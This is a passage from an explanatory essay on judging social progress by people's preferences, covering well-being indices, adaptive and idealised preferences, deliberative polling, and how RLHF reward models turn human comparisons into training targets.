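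ONS did not add fast food to the national statistics. It later explained that it chose its measures using further research and expert advice as well as public feedback. That is a sensible way to design statistics, but it means the consultation was only one influence on the standard. ONS also warned that the debate was not a statistical exercise and that its findings did not necessarily represent the population. People who send in a postcard about well-being may differ from people who don't.

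The result was a collection of measures covering ten areas of life, with no overall score. Heys (2026), in *How the ONS is streamlining its approach to national well-being*, describes the current arrangement of quarterly headline measures and a fuller annual dashboard. If health improves while job security gets worse, the dashboard shows both changes, but readers have to decide for themselves whether the country is closer to what its people want.

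### Letting the public set the weights

To turn several measures into one verdict, someone has to give each of them a weight. Suppose statisticians score income and free time on scales of equal length, and that over some period income rises by 2 units while free time falls by 3. If income has a weight of 0.7 and free time 0.3, the overall change is

0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = +0.5

With the weights the other way round, it is

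0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.5

So the same facts count as progress for someone who cares mainly about money and as decline for someone who cares mainly about time.

Since 2011, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has let visitors to its Better Life Index website set the weights used to rank countries, rather than choosing them itself. In the version updated in 2025, a visitor rates each of 11 dimensions of life from 0 to 10, and each dimension's weight is its rating divided by the total. The explanation in OECD's *Better Life Index* gives the example of a user who rates knowledge and skills at 10 and the other ten dimensions at 5. The total is 60, so knowledge and skills get about 16.7 per cent of the weight and each other dimension gets about 8.3 per cent.

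The visitor controls only part of the calculation. OECD staff chose the 11 dimensions and the 24 indicators that measure them, and they give the indicators within a dimension equal weight. Work and job quality, for instance, is the average of the employment rate, the gender wage gap and the share of people who work long hours. A visitor who cares about unemployment but not about long hours cannot change those weights.

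By the end of 2017, about 130,000 users had shared their weights. *What matters the most to people* (Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto, 2018) found that users in OECD countries gave the most weight to health, followed by life satisfaction, education and work-life balance. They gave noticeably less weight to safety, the environment, housing, jobs, income, community and civic engagement. These users were not a representative sample of the public. Only 41 per cent were women, more than half were between 15 and 34, and all of them had chosen to enter their weights on a website about well-being statistics. The website can't identify unique users, so some people may be counted more than once.

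A smaller set of users in Balestra and colleagues' study also reported how satisfied they were with each dimension of their lives. On most dimensions, including jobs, housing and health, people who were more satisfied gave the dimension more weight, though one might have expected people to stress what they lacked. Perhaps they had worked hardest for the things they valued, or perhaps they had come to value what they already had. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, and they give an independent standard for judging how people's lives are going only if the first one is.

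### Wishes and their costs

One objection to surveys of this kind is that people can wish for things without having to give anything up. A man asked separately whether he wants better hospitals, shorter hours and lower taxes can say yes to all three. A government that took his answers as its target couldn't achieve all of them at once, and it would not know which he would give up first. Balestra and colleagues concede that the Better Life Index has a version of this fault, because users rate each dimension by itself and may not realise that a high rating for one lowers the share of the others. Someone who gives every dimension the top mark has not shown which ones matter more to them.

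One remedy is to have people divide a fixed budget, so that they can't put everything first. Balestra and colleagues describe an online survey by Becchetti and others in which Italian newspaper readers divided 100 units of money among 11 areas of well-being. They gave the most to health, then to education and training, then to work and life balance. But the answers mix what people value with what they think money can do. Someone who values friendship most may give it nothing because they doubt that government spending can provide it.

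*Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) avoided using money by having people choose between bundles of good things. The final version, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014, is probably the most thorough attempt so far to derive the weights of a progress index from the public's preferences.

Their starting point was the way economists measure consumption. If a family buys one more coat and two fewer haircuts, a statistician can add up the changes by multiplying each by its price, since prices reflect what people will give up for things. Nobody sells health or a clear conscience by the unit. So the researchers set out to estimate from a survey what the prices would otherwise supply. Writing w₁ for a person's level of health, w₂ for her freedom and so on, the change in her well-being index is

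b₁Δw₁ + b₂Δw₂ + … + bₙΔwₙ

where Δ means "change in" and each b is the value to her of a little more of that aspect, compared with the others.

Benjamin and colleagues compiled 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics. In December 2011 they recruited Americans online, and they analysed the answers of 4,608 who spent at least eight minutes on the survey. Each person saw 30 hypothetical choices between two options, and said which option they preferred and how strongly. For example, Option 1 might leave their health somewhat better over the next four years, while Option 2 might leave their finances much more secure, with everything else equal. A computer picked the aspects and the sizes of the differences at random. In most scenarios half the aspects favoured each option, so people had to make trade-offs. From these answers, the researchers could calculate how much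 each aspect affected people's preferences on average.

In some choices, respondents considered their own lives, and in others they voted on a national policy that would affect everybody in the same way. The table shows how some aspects ranked among the 108 that appeared in both kinds of choice.

| Aspect | Rank in personal choices | Rank in policy votes |
|---|---|---|
| Overall well-being of oneself and one's family | 1 | 3 |
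| Health | 3 | 6 |
| Being a good, moral person and living by one's values | 4 | 2 |
| Financial security | 6 | 8 |
| Having options in life and freedom to choose | 9 | 1 |
| Not being deceived | 23 | 5 |
| Being free of pain | 49 | 10 |
| Being free of emotional abuse | 68 | 16 |

In the policy votes, freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power, which had no personal counterpart, ranked above all of these. The size of the economy would have ranked 89th.

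In 2011 Britain's ONS began asking people how satisfied they were with their lives, how worthwhile they found what they did, and how happy and how anxious they had felt the day before. In the American survey, feeling that one's activities are worthwhile had a weight of 0.28 and not feeling anxious had a weight of 0.13. Averaging the four British questions equally would give anxiety too much influence, at least judged by these respondents' preferences. An item modelled on Cantril's ladder ranked only 103rd in the American survey. Benjamin and colleagues had expected it near the top, and suggest that people may have read it as a question about outranking others.

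Trade-off questions answer the objection about what people would give up, but only for trade-offs within one person's life. In the policy votes, every gain and loss applied equally to the whole nation, so respondents never had to say how much of their own income they would give up for a stranger's operation. The researchers did include scenarios that set the respondent's interests against other people's, but left them out of this analysis. Most political disputes about progress are over who gains and who loses, as in Sen's example of the cake, and the published weights don't apply to those disputes.

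The choices were also hypothetical. Social status, power over others and a high income relative to other people had the lowest weights, near zero or negative, though much other research suggests that people care a good deal about status. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that their respondents reported the preferences they would like to have. They don't regard this as a serious fault, since a person's considered preferences may be a better guide to her welfare than her impulses. That may be right, but the index would then measure what people wish they wanted. If people in a town wanted status but wished they didn't, the index would give status little weight even though they spent their money on it.

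### Who writes the list

Experts chose the components and weights of the older and better-known indices. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income, using weights set by its designers. The economist Arthur Okun's "misery index" adds the inflation rate to the unemployment rate, which treats a percentage point of either as equally bad. Benjamin and colleagues call such weights ad hoc. In the policy votes, their respondents put low unemployment well above low inflation, although they had to judge what "much higher" meant for each without percentage points to go by.

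The researchers argue that relying on what people say they care about is more attractive than relying on experts' opinions about what people ought to care about. This is a good argument about the weights, but it works less well for the list, which the researchers wrote themselves from English-language sources and their own reflections. They acknowledge that the sources rarely mention what they call "dirty" aspects, such as racist aims. A resident who wants the park closed to a religious minority would have found nothing on the list that expressed his wish. Most readers will be glad of the omission, but the researchers and the writers they drew on made it before anyone had voted.

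The list also has to avoid counting anything twice. "The happiness of your family" and "the overall well-being of you and your family" overlap, so an index that included both would count a child's happiness twice. Benjamin and colleagues propose testing for overlap by measuring how much people value an improvement in the first aspect alone, in the second alone, and in both together. If people value the combined improvement less than the sum of the separate ones, the aspects overlap and one of them should be removed.

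The International Panel on Social Progress instead argued for its list of values. In the Panel's chapter on how to judge progress, Richardson and colleagues defend well-being, freedom, esteem, solidarity, cultural goods and the environment as basic values. They add principles that apply to conduct, such as respect for basic rights, toleration and the rule of law. To show how values differ from principles, they give the example of a man who steals from his rich uncle to buy medicine for infants. The outcome is better because fewer infants die, but he had no right to steal. They think that a judgment of progress should cover how a society achieves its results as well as the results themselves.

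A survey of outcomes can easily miss what people think about the means of achieving them. A respondent who prefers the nation in which people are healthier may still object to some ways of improving health. The Panel's approach makes the bridge premises visible, so a reader who thinks solidarity is overrated can look up the argument and dispute it. Its weakness is that it doesn't produce a single number, because Richardson and colleagues would only summarise the indicators in report cards for public discussion, without combining them. A survey can produce a number, but its users still need a reason to accept the list of outcomes behind it.

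### One country at two dates

The two sets of weights in the example, which so far have belonged to different people, could also belong to one country at different times. In 1990 everybody gives income a weight of 0.7 and free time 0.3. By 2020 everybody gives income 0.3 and free time 0.7. Between those years, income rises by 2 units and free time falls by 3. The country has gained 0.5 by the 1990 weights and lost 1.5 by the 2020 weights.

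Everyone agrees within each year, so there are no conflicting rankings to combine and Arrow's theorem is not relevant. Even a perfect voting rule would return the unanimous view of whichever year the researcher chose. Averaging the two sets of weights would give a loss of 0.5, but this assumes that what people wanted in 1990 and in 2020 should count equally. It would also leave out what people wanted in 2005 and what they will want in 2050, which nobody can survey yet.

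Scoring each change by the weights people hold when it begins can show progress even when a country ends up where it started. Suppose that after 2020 the country reverses everything, losing the 2 units of income and regaining the 3 units of free time. By the weights of 2020, this is a gain of 1.5. The record then shows a gain of 0.5 followed by a gain of 1.5, although income and free time are back at their 1990 levels.

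The weights may have moved because people's circumstances changed while their tastes stayed the same. A family with plenty of time and little money will give up many free evenings for a pay rise, but once it has money and no free evenings, it will want some of them back. For this reason, Benjamin and colleagues say that their weights are reliable only for small changes, and that governments should measure them again regularly, as they do prices.

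In that case there may still be one right answer. A researcher could describe both whole lives, the one with more time and the one with more money, and ask people which they prefer. If tastes are constant, respondents in 1990 and 2020 should give the same answer. The index alone can also settle some cases if people prefer balanced mixtures to lopsided ones. A change that scores as a loss by the weights people held at the start has made them worse off, however large the change is, but one that scores as a gain may not have made them better off, because the things they were losing became more valuable to them as they ran short. In the example, the move from 1990 to 2020 scores as a gain by the 1990 weights, and the move back scores as a gain by the 2020 weights, so the two scores can't show which life people prefer.

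But if tastes themselves have changed, the question about whole lives has different answers in 1990 and 2020, and better measurement won't reconcile them. As with Prohibition, the descriptive claim must then specify a date, and a government deciding what to do today still has to choose which date's wants to follow.

More than a decade after the national debate, the ONS asked in *Measuring Progress* (2022) whether leaving the European Union, the pandemic and the rising cost of living had affected what mattered most to people. The OECD warns that releases of its index are not comparable, because the indicators and assumptions change between them. So although someone can use the index to see which country best fits her priorities this year, she can't compare two releases to find out whether her own country has made progress.

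### How much wants differ, and how much they are shared

The best evidence on change over decades comes from the World Values Survey, in which researchers have asked people in many countries many of the same questions since 1981. Its seventh round, combined with the parallel European study, covers more than 156,000 people surveyed in 92 countries and regions from 2017 to 2022, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*. An eighth round began in January 2024, and the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* gives its planned period as 2024 to 2026.

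In Australia, the share of respondents who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 per cent in the country's first survey to 18 per cent in the most recent one. In Pakistan, it rose from 32 to 49 per cent. The gap between countries in acceptance of homosexuality more than doubled between the first round and the seventh, mainly because rich Western countries became more accepting while many others hardly changed. Neighbouring countries, however, have tended to grow more alike.

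These figures give researchers little reason to wait for the world's values to converge on a single standard. They are less informative about individuals, because the survey interviews new people each time. A country's average can shift because people change their minds or because older people die and younger people replace them. The difference matters to anyone who thinks that people's earlier wishes lose their authority once they have thought better of them. An opinion about whether divorce is ever justified is also not quite a report of what someone wants, though it will affect whether they see an easier divorce law as progress.

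Differences between groups at one time are often small. Among Better Life Index users in 2014, men gave income 0.64 percentage points more of their total weight than women did. An equal split would give each dimension 9.09 per cent. Users over 55 gave work-life balance about 1.2 points less than users under 25, and the environment about 1.2 points more. Balestra and colleagues found that sex, age, region and the living conditions in a user's country together explain only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in the weights. Some of the remaining variation surely comes from careless clicking, but much of it is probably real disagreement between people of the same age, sex and region, so sorting the public into the usual demographic groups won't produce groups that agree.

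The group differences also vary from one country to the next. Balestra and colleagues cite an experiment by Decancq and Watson in which men put less weight on health than women did in Belgium, but more in Colombia.

The American survey found much more agreement between groups about private life than about policy. Benjamin and colleagues compared the weights of men and women, rich and poor, young and old, religious and less religious, and liberals, moderates and conservatives. The correlations between groups ran from 0.86 to 0.91 for personal choices and from 0.60 to 0.81 for policy votes, where 1 would mean that two sets of weights rose and fell exactly together. Part of the drop arises because there were fewer answers about policy, which makes those estimates noisier, but some of the gaps are too wide for noise to explain. Liberals ranked the condition of animals, nature and the environment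 first among the aims of policy, and conservatives ranked it 113th. Conservatives ranked people's ability to have and raise children 8th, and liberals ranked it 111th.

Health comes first or close to first in nearly all of these studies, whether people tick boxes, divide a budget or choose between lives. Family and economic security came near the top in the British and American surveys, but Better Life Index users ranked safety, jobs and income well below health. Because the methods have different faults, their agreement is decent evidence that most people want health, at least in the richer countries where most of the studies took place. Cantril's interviews, which included much poorer countries, suggest that a decent standard of living is also widely wanted.

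People can value the same thing and still want different outcomes, as when two patients who agree about the value of health both need the last bed in an intensive care ward. But where one person's gain needn't be another's loss, a shared desire can settle whether a change is progress even when the exact weights people give to different goals are uncertain. Suppose a vaccination programme raises everyone's health by 3 units and lowers everyone's income by 1 unit. It moves people towards what they want as long as a unit of health matters more than a third as much to them as a unit of income. The average Better Life Index user gives health more weight than income, so the conclusion would hold even if the survey had a large error or the next generation's preferences changed considerably.

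## Mistaken and adapted desires, and attempts to correct them since the 1970s

People who want to be healthy may still be poor judges of how healthy they are. In 1944, the year after a famine in Bengal, the All India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed the people of Singur, near Calcutta. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Amartya Sen later pointed out that widows in the survey had reported far less illness than widowers. Many widows in rural Bengal were poor and had little standing in their families, so he thought they reported less illness because they had come to regard poor health as normal, not because they were healthier.

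The answers alone can't confirm this, because the widows may have been younger than the widowers or less willing to complain to an interviewer. A doctor would have to examine both groups to find out. But if Sen was right, even correctly recorded answers could have given the government a reason to send its doctors to the men.

False beliefs can lead people to want the wrong things. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), the philosopher David Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. People can also not want something that would benefit them, such as a pineapple they would love if they tried it. Not every false belief distorts what someone wants, since a woman who doesn't know she is ill can still want to be well.

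Accurate information would help in these cases, but it might not help a woman who knows she is ill and has stopped wanting treatment because she never expects to get any. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, a preference shaped by what a person thinks is attainable.

### The fox and the grapes

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster explained adaptive preferences with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In a 1982 essay, *Sour grapes*, he used it against every variety of utilitarianism that judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By these theories, the fox loses nothing if somebody shuts him out of the vineyard, because he doesn't want the grapes. But his conviction that he would never get them is the reason he doesn't want them. Elster asked why people's wants should decide what a society does when the available options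 have already shaped those wants.

LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, in Elster's account, the fox changes his mind unconsciously, in reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach. This distinguishes him from a Buddhist who deliberately trains himself to want less.

Elster also argued in *Sour Grapes*, published a year after the essay, that wants would give no guidance if they adapted without limit. Suppose the residents of the town with one free plot would come to want whatever the council built there. The hospital, the park and the factory would then satisfy them equally well, and a survey of their future satisfaction couldn't help the council choose. People adapt only in part, and residents of a town without a hospital would probably still want treatment for appendicitis. But the more people adapt, the less such a survey would help.

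Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum used adaptive preferences to argue against judging people's lives only by their satisfaction or desires. Sen thought that people who have been deprived for a long time often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems feasible, so he preferred to judge their lives by their capabilities. Nussbaum went further and listed capabilities that she thought every government should secure for its citizens, including bodily health and control over their surroundings. On either view, a sick widow has a claim to medical care even if she says she is content.

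### Progress by wanting less

If progress means only that people come closer to having what they want, a government can achieve it by providing more or by getting people to want less. Suppose 80 girls finishing primary school in a district want to go on to secondary school, which has 40 places for girls. The government could build more classrooms, or teachers could persuade 40 of them that secondary school is not for girls.

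| | Girls who want a place | Places | Girls who want a place but lack one |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| After building classrooms | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| After discouraging girls | 40 | 40 | 0 |

By the wants that girls have afterwards, both policies succeed completely, and discouragement is cheaper.

A researcher can tell them apart by judging progress against the wants recorded in the first survey. By that standard, discouragement has achieved nothing, because 40 of the girls who originally wanted a place still don't have one. This is a good reason to state which date's desires are being used to measure progress, but the method works only if the first survey came before the discouragement. If parents and teachers have been telling girls for generations that school is for boys, even the first survey may find only 40 who want to go.

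### When adaptation is reasonable

A theorist who sets aside the girls' answers has to decide which of their desires to discount. That decision relies on the theorist's judgment, which the proposal was meant to replace with the group's own. Telling a woman that she doesn't really want the life she says she wants may also insult her, especially if the person telling her is a foreign academic.

Much adaptation is sensible. A man of 40 who gives up hope of playing professional football and takes up coaching has adapted his desires to what he can get, and he would be worse off if he hadn't. A woman who loses her sight may come to care more about music. Discounting these preferences would mean treating both people as deprived of things they have good reason to stop wanting.

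Elster's distinction between unconscious and deliberate changes in desires doesn't separate the good cases from the bad ones. A girl whose parents can't afford a piano may take up singing without realising why, and singing may still be a good thing for her to love. A woman who can't afford to leave a violent husband may deliberately reason her way into being content with him, but most people would think her contentment a poor reason not to help her. Her case is troubling because of the violence and her lack of any way out.

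LibreTexts makes a similar judgment when it says that adapted people report more well-being than their objective circumstances warrant. A researcher can't decide how much is warranted without a standard other than the person's report. *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* argues more generally that nobody can justify a policy on well-being without taking a stand on what a good life is.

A more modest approach is to treat signs of adaptation as a reason to ask people again after their options have changed. A government that suspects the widows of Singur have given up on medicine can open a free clinic and see whether they use it. If they do, and are glad of it, their earlier silence was a poor guide to what they wanted. This approach lets the widows make the final judgment, although the government must decide that a clinic is worth opening before they ask for one.

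### What people would want if they knew more

Since the 1970s, many philosophers have tried to correct people's desires without substituting their own. They count idealised preferences, which are what a person would want if better informed and reasoning well. Sobel traces the idea to Mill's test of asking people who have experienced two options which they prefer, and lists Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and John Harsanyi among those who developed or endorsed it.

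Full-information theories are attractive partly because they connect a person's good to the person. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds it appealing to think that what is good for someone depends on something in them. Otherwise, they might reasonably wonder why they should take any interest in it.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt made an influential proposal to test desires by "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive this process. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor who has been offered a job in Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy. Suppose he is reluctant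 only because a childhood holiday left him with a horror of California. If the horror would fade once he had thought hard about life there, Brandt would tell him to discount it.

Psychologists could study whether a desire would survive Brandt's test, and for a few desires they could even run it, so on his theory value remains largely an empirical matter. But learning the facts may not undo adaptation. A woman who grew up believing that her own health hardly matters could learn everything about medicine and still not want treatment, because nothing she learned contradicts how little she cares about herself. The resignation that worried Sen would then pass Brandt's test.

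### Lonnie's glass of milk

Peter Railton, another American philosopher, developed a more detailed version in "Moral Realism" (1986). His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse because it is hard to digest.

Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination and knows all the facts about Lonnie's body, mind, history and circumstances, along with the laws of nature that govern them. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were about to take Lonnie's place, rather than what he wants in his own position, because the two have different needs. Lonnie-Plus wants no more information, for instance, since he already has it all. But he knows that Lonnie needs water, so if he were about to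 take Lonnie's place, he would want to want clear fluids.

Railton says that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the facts behind Lonnie-Plus's advice, such as Lonnie's dehydration and how his stomach works, and not because of the advice itself. These facts make up what Railton calls Lonnie's objective interest. In general, something is good for a person if it would satisfy one of that person's objective interests.

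Railton also describes how people can discover their interests without an ideal adviser. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he sees a familiar 7-Up sign, buys several bottles out of homesickness, and feels much better the next day. After a few more illnesses abroad, he has learned to avoid milk and want clear drinks, though he may never know why they help. Railton thinks such trial and error tends to bring people's wants closer to their interests.

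If Railton is right, people will usually judge their own interests better than outsiders can, and will get better at it with experience. They will also agree most about what is desirable where they are most alike and where trial and error works well. Railton doesn't claim to have confirmed these predictions, but health ranks high in many surveys, which fits the last one, since everyone has a body and soon notices when it hurts.

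Trial and error can also fail. Railton says that people often live a normal life without ever recognising some of their most fundamental interests. A culture can pass on what earlier generations learned about living well, but it can also teach people to want things that are bad for them. A girl who has never met an educated woman has little chance of discovering by experience that she would have liked school.

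### Is value still a matter of fact?

On Railton's theory, what is good for someone is as much a matter of fact as their weight. In *Facts and values* (2003), he describes his approach to the divide between facts and values as an attempt to "harden up values". He compares interests to chemical valence, which governs how atoms combine. Physicists can explain valence by the structure of the atom, and chemists still use it to explain reactions. Similarly, Lonnie's interests can be made up of facts about bodies and societies and still explain why he feels better after the 7-Up.

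But researchers cannot interview Lonnie-Plus. Railton admits that informing people may change the wants a researcher hopes to observe, and that there may be no definite fact about what Lonnie-Plus would want. Someone who learns about the cruelty of a trade and then its profits may end up with different desires from someone who learns about the profits first. Railton hopes that the order makes no difference, but calls this "a big 'if'".

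His theory also covers only what is good for a person, which he distinguishes from what is morally good. He accepts that some people's makeup may give them objective interests in things most of us find repulsive. A resident who wants the park closed to a religious minority might therefore still want this with full information, and closing it might even be good for him. Information would remove his desire only if the desire rested on a mistake.

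Railton's theory concerns what is good for a particular person, while the philosopher David Lewis offered a theory of value in general. The summary of *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), a reprint of a 1989 paper, defines values as all and only the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. To complete the definition, Lewis has to say what valuing is, what sorts of things can be values, what conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the connection between values and what we would value is necessary. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, which is close to the definition Moore had attacked. The ideal conditions involve imagining the thing as fully as possible.

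Lewis says his theory reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology. People can still be wrong about value, because they can misjudge how they would respond to something if they imagined it fully. He denies that different things would have been values if we had been disposed differently, but concedes that his theory "comes too close for comfort" to implying this. The same worry arises about the discouraged schoolgirls, because if a government could change what people would value even after full reflection, it might seem to have changed what is valuable.

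The question of who "we" are raises the problem of disagreement again. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes nonconvergence as a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's, since people may respond differently to the same thing even under ideal conditions. If hospital supporters and factory supporters still disagree after full reflection, a psychologist could establish what each group would value, but the council would need a rule for combining their idealised preferences. Arrow's theorem applies to these preferences as much as to any others.

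### Can one adviser know every life?

Lonnie-Plus only has to compare drinks. Advising someone on whether to become a nun or an actress is much harder, because he would need to know what each life is like. Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that some of this can be learned only by living that life.

Suppose the adviser tries out each life in turn. If she remembers the theatre when she enters the convent, she won't find out what convent life is like for a woman who has never known anything else. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she can experience both properly, but she then has to recover all her memories and choose. She thought the stage vain when she was a nun and the convent a prison when she was an actress. Even with both sets of memories, she may not reach a single verdict, or one that does justice to both lives. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's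 diagnosis that full information removes limits that are part of what enables people to value things as they do.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, the philosopher Connie Rosati (1995) argued that even a clear verdict might not concern the person who receives it. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her ideal adviser needs empathy to understand how this hurts them. If she lacks empathy herself, she may have no more reason to follow the adviser's wishes than a person who hates chocolate has to order chocolate pie because an imaginary self loves it.

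Rosati also doubted that such an adviser could exist. Choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of resolute obtuseness means deciding which feelings to develop, whereas choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream doesn't change anyone's taste. To appreciate both lives fully, someone would have to change so completely from one to the other that she might have no settled character left on which to base a preference.

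Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that the adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only to theories that require knowing everything. They might not apply to a theory based on what a woman would want if she knew as much as she is capable of knowing.

The writer Gwern posted a summary of the debate, *Against utilitarianism*, on the forum LessWrong, partly because the debate bears on a proposal that AI systems should act on people's extrapolated wishes. In a related reply to Sobel, the summary argues that his objections work only if the adviser may never make a mistake, a standard that almost no moral theory could meet. One reader added that if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some another, the two lives may be incomparable.

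These replies defend a modest form of idealisation. Every well-informed Lonnie would choose water over milk, so we need not settle which of them is the true one. Similarly, we can be confident that a town's residents would reject a water supply if they knew it carried typhoid. But the replies help less with choices between a more religious and a more secular society, or between a life in business and one in the arts. People often disagree about progress because they disagree about choices like these.

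### The watch and the ice cream

Anyone who corrects people's desires also has to say what counts as a correction. The philosopher David Enoch argued in "Why Idealize?" (2005) that theories like Brandt's and Railton's have no good way to do this. We replace a watch's flat battery because the watch may otherwise show the wrong time. If the correct time were simply whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to change the battery. Similarly, if people's desires are what make things good, there seems to be no reason to correct them. If the correction is meant to help people detect what is good, then something other than their desires must make things good.

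Sobel answers with the example of an ice-cream tasting. To find out which flavour someone likes best, testers might have her rinse her mouth between samples, so that she responds to each ice cream as it really is, unaffected by the last one. They don't need a view about which flavour ought to win, or even to know which one she is eating. Sobel argues that information, like the rinse, lets people respond to larger choices as they really are. When the woman learns what marriage to her sweetheart would be like, her desire is for the first time a response to the marriage she would actually get.

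This is a convincing defence of telling people the truth about their options, and it doesn't require the researcher to know in advance what is good, but it is less convincing for other ideal conditions. Suppose the council shows residents a film about a child who died on the way to a distant hospital, and then one about a family that lost its home when the father couldn't find work. Both films are true, but the council must still decide how long each should be, and whether to poll people while they are upset or a week later when they are calm. Strong feeling may distort people's judgment, but they may also soon stop caring about strangers, and the facts about hospitals and factories don't settle which answers to trust.

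Enoch allowed that his objection has less force against philosophers who openly propose a new meaning for "good" rather than claim to describe the existing one. Sobel says that many defenders of idealisation, including Brandt, Railton and Lewis, present their theories as proposals of this kind. But a council that adopts such a definition still needs the bridge premise that people should get what they would want under the stated conditions. This is more plausible than the premise that people should get whatever they want, since it wouldn't require giving Lonnie his milk. But it is still a value judgment, and so is the choice of conditions.

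### Asking people again after they have learned more

People can become better informed, even if nobody can become fully informed. The American political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling, which compares what people think before and after they study a question. Organisers interview a random sample of the public and invite them to meet, usually for a weekend. They send participants briefing materials, which advocates on different sides have ideally checked for balance. Participants discuss the issue in small groups with a moderator and question experts and politicians who disagree with one another. Then they answer the original questions again.

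The random sample makes the participants more representative than the people who chose to set weights on the Better Life Index website, as long as most of those invited turn up. In the late 1990s, electricity companies in Texas held several of these polls with their customers, and after the discussions more of the participants said they were willing to pay extra for renewable power. If they had learned that wind power cost less than they thought, their new answers were better informed. But they may also have wanted to look public-spirited, or been swayed by the most persuasive speakers. Some who said they would pay a higher bill might not have done so in practice.

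A poll's organisers can rule out some of these explanations by interviewing a similar group who didn't attend, to see whether opinion was shifting anyway, and by testing participants' knowledge before and after. They could also give a second group an equally fair briefing in a different order. If both groups ended up with the same views, that would be some evidence that order doesn't matter, as Railton hoped.

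None of these checks would show that the new preferences are better than the old ones. Thurstone's pupils also changed their minds, about gambling, after watching a single film. A test can show that a participant now knows what a hospital costs, and her earlier opinion may have rested on a wrong figure. But two participants who learn the same figure can draw opposite conclusions, because one cares more about the sick and the other about taxes. If opinion moves towards the hospital, a supporter of the factory can accept that the participants learned a great deal and still think they now have the wrong priorities.

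The method also doesn't reliably undo adaptation. A woman who has never expected much may raise her hopes when she meets others who expect more, or she may sit quietly while they talk.

Even a perfect weekend of deliberation could change only the attendees' views. Suppose 300 residents deliberate and come to favour the hospital, while most of the others still want the factory. If the council builds the hospital, it can claim to give people what they would have wanted if they had attended, but most of them will get something they don't want.

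## How AI training turns people's choices into a target, 2017 to now

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), AI developers show people two outputs from an AI system, ask which is better, and train the system to produce more outputs like the ones people chose. These judgments are usually much quicker than those in deliberative polls, which give people a weekend to think before they answer.

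Developers train AI systems on human preferences because many goals are hard to write down. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, gets a numerical reward for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In a video game, the reward can be the points on the screen. But nobody has a formula for rewarding a robot correctly for scrambling an egg, although most people can tell a well-scrambled egg from a bad one.

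### From comparisons to a trained system

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with people's judgments. Their method repeats three steps:

1. People watch two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and say which is better. They can also call the clips equally good, or say that they can't compare them.
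2. The researchers fit a second program, called a reward model, to these answers, so that it gives higher scores to the behaviour people prefer.
3. The first program practises, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores from the reward model.

The reward model scores most of the program's behaviour. The researchers needed human feedback on less than 1 per cent of the program's interactions with its surroundings, and contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison. With about an hour of human time, the researchers trained a simulated robot to do a backflip.

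"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) left out any pair of clips that people said they couldn't compare. This does little harm when the task is a backflip. But someone who can't say whether a religious or a secular answer is better has also expressed a view about values, and dropping the pair loses that view.

Developers of chatbots follow the same steps with written answers in place of clips. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and people compare two of its answers to the same request. To fit the reward model, developers usually assume that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

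P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, and the expression on the right is the logistic function. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as A's lead grows. Developers estimate the scores from people's choices. If 84 per cent prefer A, its score is higher by the natural logarithm of 84/16, or about 1.66.

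Thurstone's law of comparative judgment makes the same kind of inference but uses a bell curve instead of the logistic function. On his scale, a preference of 84 per cent gave a distance of about 1. The two models use different units, but their predictions are very close. In the earlier example of three offences, his model predicted 93 per cent and Bradley–Terry predicts 92. Both scales have an arbitrary zero, so a high Bradley–Terry score shows only that people chose an answer over the alternatives, which may all have been bad.

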